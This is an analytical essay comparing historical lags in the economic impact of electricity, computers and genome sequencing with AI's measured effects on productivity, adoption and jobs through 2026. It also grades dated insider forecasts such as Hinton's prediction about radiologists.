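In 1987 computers weren't really everywhere. The first explanation Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* is that computers were a small share of the capital stock. David puts their share of all services from business equipment at 0.56% in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Computerisation of the economy in the late 1980s was therefore about as far along as the electrification of American factories at the start of the twentieth century. According to The New York Review of Books, only one American worker in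 four used a computer in mid-1987.

Many firms also used their new personal computers the way the Taftville mill used its motor. They ran software that imitated the old mainframe's cheap display terminals, so clerks entered the same data in the same way on a much better machine.

David thought the parallel was a fair reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but no reason to expect them to follow the same path as the electric motor. He was right to be cautious, because the surge of the 1920s began half a century of fast growth, while the computer surge faded after about ten years. The analogy therefore explained the delay better than it predicted what followed.

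### How investment can hide gains and then inflate them

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled part of this story mathematically in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A broadly useful new technology leads firms to spend heavily on redesigning processes, retraining staff and organising data. National accounts mostly miss this investment because nobody sells the result.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 tables a year. One year, ten of them stop making tables and redesign the workshop around new software. The firm makes 90 tables, so its measured productivity, or output per worker, falls by 10%. The ten workers have produced a better way of making tables, which is valuable, but statisticians don't count it. The next year all 100 go back to making tables and, thanks to the redesign, they make 105. Measured productivity rises by nearly 17%. This overstates the gain, because part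 of the increase is a return on the previous year's uncounted work.

For a whole economy, the error is approximately:

measured productivity growth = true growth − (*a* × growth of uncounted investment) + (*b* × growth of the uncounted stock)

Here *a* is the value of the uncounted investment as a share of output, and *b* is the share of output earned by the stock of past investments. At first, investment grows quickly and the stock is small, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock is still growing, so measured growth is too high. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, which gives the J-curve its name.

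Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that if the national accounts had included the uncounted investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, measured American total factor productivity would have been 15.9% higher by the end of 2017. They inferred the value of that investment from how much more stock market investors paid for firms that spent more on the technology, so the estimate depends on how accurately investors valued those firms.

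The J-curve can explain why productivity statistics might look flat during a real transformation, but flat statistics aren't evidence that one is happening. The firm would still have made 90 tables if the ten workers had spent their year on a redesign that didn't work.

### Measured lags across many technologies

Economists study electricity and computers because both eventually changed the economy greatly, so they are a poor sample of new technologies in general. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses a broader sample. It estimates how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the internet. The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the final version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the average was 45.

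These figures measure the time until a country starts using a technology, though people sometimes quote them as the time it takes to transform an economy. They also include many poor countries, while the estimate for steam and motor ships in the United States was only 25 years. Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates rather than observing them. Use of a technology tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so they estimated the starting date from how far the growth had already slowed. In almost a third of cases, this method dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention, and they dropped those cases.

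The trend in adoption lags is more relevant to AI than the average lag. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years sooner after its invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. But at that rate, a lag of 15 years would shrink to nothing in another 35, and Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't go on forever.

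Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of that fall may be due to missing data, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 40 years, and a country that hasn't adopted it has no lag to measure. But the fall is too large, and began too long ago, for this to explain all of it.

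Access to new technologies now spreads much faster than it did in Edison's day, but developing economies on average used these technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones. That gap widened over time for older technologies, though it shows signs of closing for the newest. Neither dataset measures the delay that mattered most in American factories, between buying an electric motor and rebuilding the factory around it.

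### Did the makers see the delay coming?

David thought that enthusiasts for a new technology often suffer from "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which they see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. His example was the electrical engineers of the early twentieth century, who had a clear picture of the electric factory but not of how to get there.

The human genome is a better test, because the same people put dates on their forecasts for both the technology and its effects. As director of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, Francis Collins led the public project to sequence it. When the project announced its first draft in June 2000, Collins said that genetic diagnosis of diseases would arrive within ten years and that treatments would begin to appear perhaps five years later. He expected "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine"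 in another 15 or 20 years. In 2001 he and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020.

By the institute's figures, sequencing one genome cost about $95 million in 2001, less than $50,000 in 2010 and about $1,000 by the late 2010s. In 2004 the institute had set a goal of a $1,000 genome within ten years, and the field met it only a year or two late. The goal was partly a plan, like OpenAI's research intern, because the institute was paying people to meet it. It was still a very good forecast of a drop in cost that few outsiders would have believed.

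Medicine moved much more slowly. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues published a test of 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease, using data from about 19,000 women they had followed for 12 years. The variants didn't improve predictions of who would get heart disease, and asking about family history worked better. Collins wrote in *Nature* that year that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest. He also quoted Amara's law, calling it the "first law of technology".

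By 2020 much more had reached patients. Doctors used sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and to match some cancer drugs to a tumour's mutations, and a blood test during pregnancy could detect Down's syndrome. Collins had helped discover the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, and thirty years later, in October 2019, American regulators approved a drug combination that works for about 90% of patients. But doctors still treated most people with high blood pressure without looking at their genomes. Collins's forecast of a "complete transformation" was at least six years too early, counting from 2020.

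Slow hospitals and regulators are only part of the reason genome sequencing didn't change medicine faster. Most common diseases turned out to involve hundreds or thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so doctors couldn't predict much from a patient's genome. Patel argues that what looks like slow adoption of AI may likewise be a missing capability.

In July 2000, Neil Holtzman, a paediatrician who studied genetic testing, and Theresa Marteau, a health psychologist, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that genes would predict common diseases too weakly to revolutionise medicine for most people. Their forecast was better than the one Collins made at the same time on the same question, and testing the strong claim about insiders requires this kind of comparison. But this is only one article, and people remember it because it was right, so it is weak evidence for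 that claim.

The best-known bad forecast about energy is weaker evidence. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". But Strauss was a financier by trade, and historians disagree about whether he was thinking of ordinary nuclear reactors or of fusion, then a secret programme. Engineers who would have had to build the reactors were much less optimistic. In 1951 Guy Suits, head of research at General Electric, warned that nuclear power would be expensive.

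Gordon Moore is the counterexample, an insider who correctly predicted both a technology's progress and some of its uses. In April 1965, when he ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. In the same article he said that such chips would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment. He was right about all three, years before anyone could buy them. But he gave dates only for the chips, so the article doesn't show whether he could have predicted how long the products would take. After he had co-founded Intel, an engineer there suggested building a home computer. Moore asked what people would do with it, was told that housewives could store recipes on it, and turned the idea down.

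Stories like these are a bad way to measure how often insiders are wrong, because spectacular mistakes are repeated more often than accurate forecasts. The 1954 prediction that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter" is famous because it was so wrong. A fairer method is to grade every forecast on a complete list. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright graded the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had come true in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. This fits the view that people can forecast computing capabilities well, but most of the list concerned what technology would be able to do, so it is little help in judging how well people forecast the effects.

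### Is AI in the same class as electricity?

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread at a speed set by people, organisations and institutions, and that this will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity transformed the economy too.

They expect the longest delays where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. Developers often can't discover such failures until people use the product, so developers have to start small, learn and expand, and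 a better model doesn't remove the need to check. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up of September 2025, says this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI.

Unlike electricity, AI doesn't need new wires. Edison's successors had to build power stations and string cables across a continent before most factories could buy cheap electricity, but anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day it comes out. This removes one cause of the forty-year lag, but firms still have to replace ways of working built around older technology. That may be even harder with AI. Steam-powered mills eventually wore out, which forced their owners to reconsider how they worked, but a firm's data and procedures don't wear out, according to the summary of David's 1990 article, so a firm can keep a bad filing system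 indefinitely.

Developers can also copy AI instantly. In the 1910s, an engineer who knew how to lay out an electric factory could work on only a few at a time, but an AI company that trains its model to process insurance claims gives every copy that skill. People still have to use it, though. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. That rose to 7% when GPT-5 started choosing the model for them. This example supports both the comparison with earlier technologies and the case against it. Most people had ignored a better tool that they could have selected with a click, but the company then increased its use about sevenfold by changing a default, which no maker of electric motors could have done.

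The most serious reply is that AI may help with its own installation. A motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but AI agents can now do software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, including much of the work of connecting a model to a company's records. In the table workshop, AI might do the redesign that took ten people a year, and the dip in the J-curve would almost disappear. Cheaper redesign would also weaken David's main explanation for the delay, that replacing a working factory didn't pay. New firms could start with AI and have no old procedures to replace.

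How much AI can speed its own adoption depends on why firms are slow to adopt it. AI can write the code and draft the training manual, but it can't yet accept legal liability for a wrong diagnosis or make two department heads agree on which of them will lose staff. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it as a magic solvent for human institutions. Anyone who expects AI to speed its own adoption should say which of a firm's problems it will solve and which it will only make more urgent.

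In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei listed things that would slow down even a very intelligent AI: experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, and people impose laws and habits. He still expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI's capabilities and its diffusion were both growing exponentially and fast, with diffusion somewhat behind. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. Large companies would adopt it more slowly than individual programmers because they have to get through legal and security reviews and persuade their own managers.

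At least one leading insider, Amodei, does expect a lag, but he thinks it will be short. His boldest forecast is in the field where Collins was too early. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so it takes a lot of patients to detect any benefit. The first Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised them within a year. If AI invents drugs that good, trials will delay them less. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on AI inventing such drugs, which nobody has yet shown it can do.

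The pseudonymous blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. History supports her on this narrow point, since a forecaster in 1915 who extended the previous thirty years of factory productivity would have missed the faster growth of the 1920s. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires only that the effects come late, even if they then come suddenly.

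Scott Alexander, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He pointed out that many professionals, including doctors, had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. This is good evidence about adoption but weaker evidence about reorganisation, because a doctor can ask a chatbot about a rash without changing how the hospital works.

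In November 2025, the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that AI as strong as the AI 2027 scenario describes would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Both sides accept history as a guide for the tools of 2025, but they disagree about how soon, if ever, AI will stop resembling those tools. If they are right, nobody can decide whether earlier technologies are a fair comparison without first forecasting AI's capabilities, where insiders may have an advantage.

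## How far do the measured effects of AI trail its capabilities in 2026?

Economists can already find some effects of AI, but most are small, and the clearest effects on output come from building AI systems rather than using them. ChatGPT is four years old. No statistician could have found the effect of electric motors on output in about 1887, when American factories had been using them for the same length of time.

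### From trying AI to changing how people work

The table starts with AI adoption and moves on to profit and jobs. Its first row comes from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, with totals from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rows on employees come from Gallup polls, reported in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* and, for 2025, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The consulting firm McKinsey asked managers about operating profit for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). The Census Bureau has also asked businesses twice whether AI changed their total employment, and the economist Alex Tabarrok compares the answers in *AI and Employment* (2026).

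| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (Sept–Oct 2026) |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% (Aug 2025) | 53% (Aug 2026) |
| US employees who use it at least a few times a week | 23% (Aug 2025) | 32% (Aug 2026) |
| US employees who use it daily | 10% (Aug 2025) | 16% (Aug 2026) |
| Managers who report any effect of AI on operating profit | About the same (2025) | 37% (May–June 2026) |
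| US businesses that report any effect of AI on employment | 5.4% (Dec 2023–Feb 2024) | 4.3% (Nov 2025–Feb 2026) |

Daily use of AI grew by more than half in a year, but the shares reporting an effect on profit or jobs didn't grow. The latest answers about jobs, however, are from last winter.

The measured share of businesses using AI depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. When it broadened the question to any business function, the figure rose to about 18%. Later figures may not be comparable with these, because on 19 October 2026 the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

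Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them. In September, 55.9% of the American businesses in the payments company Ramp's data paid for an AI product, and nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. The Census figure is the best of these for American business as a whole, but it gives every business the same weight, whatever its size. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. Higher use among large firms helps explain how half of employees can use AI when only a quarter of businesses do.

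Most use of AI is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, as in Narayanan's estimate, an executive gains less than 1% of a 40-hour week. It isn't surprising that nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over three years.

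A few people use AI far more than that. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed about 20,000 American workers in the summer of 2026. More than half didn't use AI for work even once a month, but 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, so the exact shares are doubtful, but usage data also show heavy concentration. Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American jobs, account for roughly 30% of the use of its model Claude.

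Few firms have reorganised work around AI, the step that took factories longest. Most are roughly where the Taftville mill was in 1895, when it had a new motor but the same looms. Tabarrok reports that 64% of businesses using AI changed nothing else in order to use it, 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

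AI's measured effects are further along in software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Such decisions change who builds the software and which companies are paid for it.

### Why time saved hasn't become profit

Eight in ten of McKinsey's survey respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their company's operating profit. About 6% both credited AI with at least 5% of that profit and called its impact significant.

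People may be misjudging their own productivity. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging how the tools affect their speed. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of American executives, whose firms' measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived.

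Real savings can also fail to show up in the accounts. A worker who finishes an hour early may spend that hour on something that wasn't worth paying for. Employers do seem to benefit from some of the saved time. Where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expected more from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. AI also costs money, and about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of it.

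Competition can also keep AI's gains from raising profits. If ten law firms can all write a memo in half the time, clients will soon pay less for memos, and the firms' profits may not rise even though the social impact is large. McKinsey's flat 37% is therefore better evidence about who keeps the gains than about whether AI produces any.

McKinsey found that the most successful companies redesign their workflows instead of inserting AI into existing ones. One would expect this from the history of the electric motor. But well-run companies may be good at both using AI and making a profit, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning workflows.

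### Building data centres and using AI

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much smaller GDP would be without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But Furman, an economist, assumes that about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American GDP. He therefore estimates that the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend.

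Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether its computers are later used productively or sit idle. Furman left productivity gains out of the estimate and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large". The build-out has also raised some prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that higher prices for memory chips and software had been enough to raise headline inflation.

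American productivity has risen above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared, and some economists give AI part of the credit. In February 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its count of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output was as high as statisticians had thought, fewer people had produced it, so productivity was higher than it had seemed. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, took the figures as a sign that AI's productivity take-off was finally visible. In March the blogger aleximas, who had previously seen no effect in the national figures, wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI was starting to show up in them.

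It is hard to establish that AI caused the productivity gains, given when they began and which industries they occurred in. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of it. Productivity did grow faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but this explained little of the national change.

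Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching for a widening gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI. The most exposed industries have faster productivity growth, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time. There is some support in these figures for the view that AI has raised productivity a little, but not enough to convince someone who doubts it.

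### Young workers and exposed jobs

Most of the dispute about AI's effect on jobs is about young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and tracked employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, according to a summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little.

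Another possible explanation is that technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and stopped when interest rates rose. To account for this, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers who were more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month. This rules out a firm-wide downturn as the cause, but not a downturn in one occupation, which could have happened if firms of every kind had hired too many junior programmers.

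In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used AI chatbots with those who didn't. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Pay and hours changed in much the same way for both groups, which ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. They also found a fall in early-career employment like the American one, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI.

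Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, while the Danish study measured whether people used it. If AI caused the fall, we would expect a larger fall at firms that use AI. But AI could also reduce jobs at firms that haven't adopted it. Such a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because it has lost customers to a competitor that uses AI.

Some American evidence does link the fall to adoption. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum found that companies that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI then hired fewer junior workers than other companies did. But few companies had placed such advertisements, and those that did may have been planning to change their staffing anyway.

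In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with unemployment among workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory found no relative rise in the exposed group. But hiring of young people into exposed jobs had weakened over the past year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…*. McCrory attributes the lack of a relative rise in unemployment to AI's uneven abilities. The US Labor Department's list of occupations includes no job in which Claude handles every task, so people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. McCrory is an insider, and the finding is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned of mass unemployment.

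McCrory's result is compatible with the one from the payroll data. American statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who takes a job in a café instead counts as employed. The effect on total employment could also be too small to notice easily. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of 1%, even if none of the people affected found other work.

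Employers' accounts differ too. In the Census Bureau's latest results, 2.0% of businesses said AI had reduced their employment over six months, and 2.3% said AI had increased it. McKinsey's figures imply that about 16% of its respondents' organisations had cut jobs because of AI over the past year. McKinsey asked later, about a longer period, and mostly reached organisations that already used AI. Firm size probably doesn't explain the difference, because large and small firms gave the Census Bureau similar answers. The bureau also asked how much work AI had taken over, and Tabarrok's figures, when combined, imply that AI had taken over "a large number" of employees' tasks at only one or two American businesses in a thousand.

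Freelancers felt the effects sooner. A client can stop hiring them without reorganising anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on an online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

Call centres are an obvious place to look for industry-wide job losses, because answering routine questions is close to an ideal task for a language model. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. If customers asked no more questions than before, call centres would need about 13% fewer agents. Lichtenberg reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth in customer support jobs through 2034, but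 that projection doesn't show that jobs have already been lost.

### What the statistics miss

Statistics are published late and then revised. Economists learned only in February 2026 that American employers had added 400,000 fewer jobs in 2025 than previously estimated. The Census Bureau finished asking about AI's effect on employment that same month, and METR's longest measured time horizon has more than doubled since then. Comparing today's models with last winter's surveys therefore makes AI's effects seem to trail its capabilities by more than they do.

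Services are especially hard to measure. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue, so falling prices can distort their estimates. If a translation agency uses AI to do twice as much work at half the price, its revenue stays the same. Unless statisticians notice the price cut, they will record no extra output. They also struggle to measure quality, since a medical appointment that ends in the right diagnosis may count the same as one that doesn't.

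GDP also leaves out most of what people get for free. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a rash instead of paying to see a doctor reduces GDP, even if the advice is just as good. When a manufacturer uses AI to design a better pump, the gain appears in the figures for pumps rather than AI.

These problems mean AI may have had large effects that nobody has measured, but they don't show that it has. People can use a technology a lot without achieving much. In the Census survey, 85% of firms using generative AI named writing or editing documents and email among their biggest uses of it, and a well-written email often achieves no more than a clumsy one. If job applicants use AI to send ten times as many applications and employers use AI to sort them, both groups use AI heavily, but each employer still hires one person.

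### Fast and slow institutions

Some institutions have adopted AI quickly. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, predicted storms' paths better than the leading physics-based models in the 2025 Atlantic season.

The centre was in an unusually good position to adopt AI. Its forecasters already compared several computer models before issuing a forecast, so they could add an AI model without changing how they worked. Every storm also tests the model within days. Even so, the forecasters still write the official forecast themselves, and a better forecast saves lives only if officials and residents act on it.

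Screening for diabetic eye disease has been much slower. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that uses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient needs to see an eye doctor, without a specialist reviewing the images. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it had detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease. Tens of millions of Americans have diabetes and need regular eye checks, but many don't get them.

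Doctors had no dedicated billing code until 2021, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, didn't set a national price until 2022. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease in a large insurance database by mid-2023. The database doesn't cover every patient, but even ten times that number would be a tiny share of the people who need the test. Patel's explanation for slow adoption, that the AI lacks some ability the job requires, doesn't fit this case well, because the trial had tested the software on the whole task in ordinary clinics.

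Medicine has been slower to adopt some uses of AI than others. In early autumn 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the average for all businesses. A clinic can, for example, use a chatbot to draft letters without waiting for a new billing code.

At least one organisation has had to make a quick, unplanned change to its rules. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free server, usually before a journal has reviewed them. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would stop accepting review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. It said language models had made such papers quick and easy to write. Hundreds of review articles were arriving every month, and the volunteer moderators no longer had time to pick out the good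 ones.

Submissions to arXiv were growing before ChatGPT, so AI was only part of the cause. But AI affected arXiv even without arXiv adopting it, because individual authors used it and left the moderators with more to read. Slow review is the reason arXiv had to change its rules so soon, whereas inside a firm it delays the benefits of AI.

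## How well have insiders forecast adoption, revenue and jobs?

In their best-known forecasts about adoption and jobs, AI developers have mostly expected change too soon. But in 2025 close observers greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, and AI companies' own revenue forecasts were also too low. Doctors and economists have made some of the same mistakes that people now mock AI researchers for.

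The table scores ten dated forecasts. Driverless-car developers count as insiders only by analogy, as Simon did, because they build AI for a single purpose. The table includes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as a sceptic.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | State in December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, autumn 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI is good at some reading tasks; radiologists are scarce | Too early |
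| Ford, August 2016 | Fully driverless cars in a ride-hailing service, in high volume | 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up on the project in 2022 | Too early |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxis that pick up anywhere, even in part of a major US city, before 2032 | 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Too late |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough cars for a million trips a day | About 2022 | More than half a million trips a week | Too early |
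| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed; Tesla's first service began in June 2025, with an employee in each car | Too early |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Programmers took up agents; most firms saw no change in output | Too early on output |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic soon afterwards, by Amodei's account, but not in general | Too early |
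| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Nearly true at Anthropic; no good worldwide figure | Probably too early |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 | Open |
| Peter McCrory, July 2026 | AI won't noticeably raise US unemployment within a year | July 2027 | Too soon to tell | Open |

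### Radiology

People usually quote only the first of the two deadlines Hinton gave at a conference in Toronto. The podcast Data Skeptic has a fuller version, in which he added "it might be ten years". That ten-year deadline passed this autumn.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about software from his advice to stop training radiologists. Gans recalls that the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object.

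The prediction about software was fairly accurate for some kinds of scan. In 2020 Google researchers published a test in which their system read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. A Swedish trial of 80,000 women then compared the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram with having AI choose which ones needed a second reader. With AI, radiologists found at least as many cancers and did 44% less reading.

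In 2018 researchers in New York found that software trained to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays usually did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia if one of the training hospitals has more pneumonia patients, but doesn't help at new hospitals.

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that now flag abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. Wu worries that radiologists who hand over these tasks will still need to know when the machine is wrong. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a strict test of the ten-year version of Hinton's forecast, under which deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, except where regulations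 require a doctor. The forecast fails that test. Radiologists also carry out procedures that image-reading software can't, such as guiding a tube through a blood vessel to block it.

The implied forecast about jobs was wrong in direction as well as timing. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

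The shortage has continued into late 2026. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the number of scans is growing fast and that there are too few radiologists to read them, though Siddiqui runs an AI company that would benefit if radiologists built more AI tools. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners rather than interpret the images, so this is better evidence of demand for scans than for radiologists.

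Radiologists do much besides reading scans, which helps to explain why good software didn't reduce their employment. In a study of three hospitals in Vancouver, published in 2013, they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as procedures, talking to other doctors and teaching. Even if software had read every scan instantly, saving much more time than real software has, each radiologist could have handled at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56 times, as many patients. If the number of scans grew by 5% a year, that growth would offset the gain in about nine years.

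Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast about software, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, because a hospital that followed it in 2016 would be short of them by now. He now forecasts that radiologists and AI will together interpret most medical images, but he gave no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

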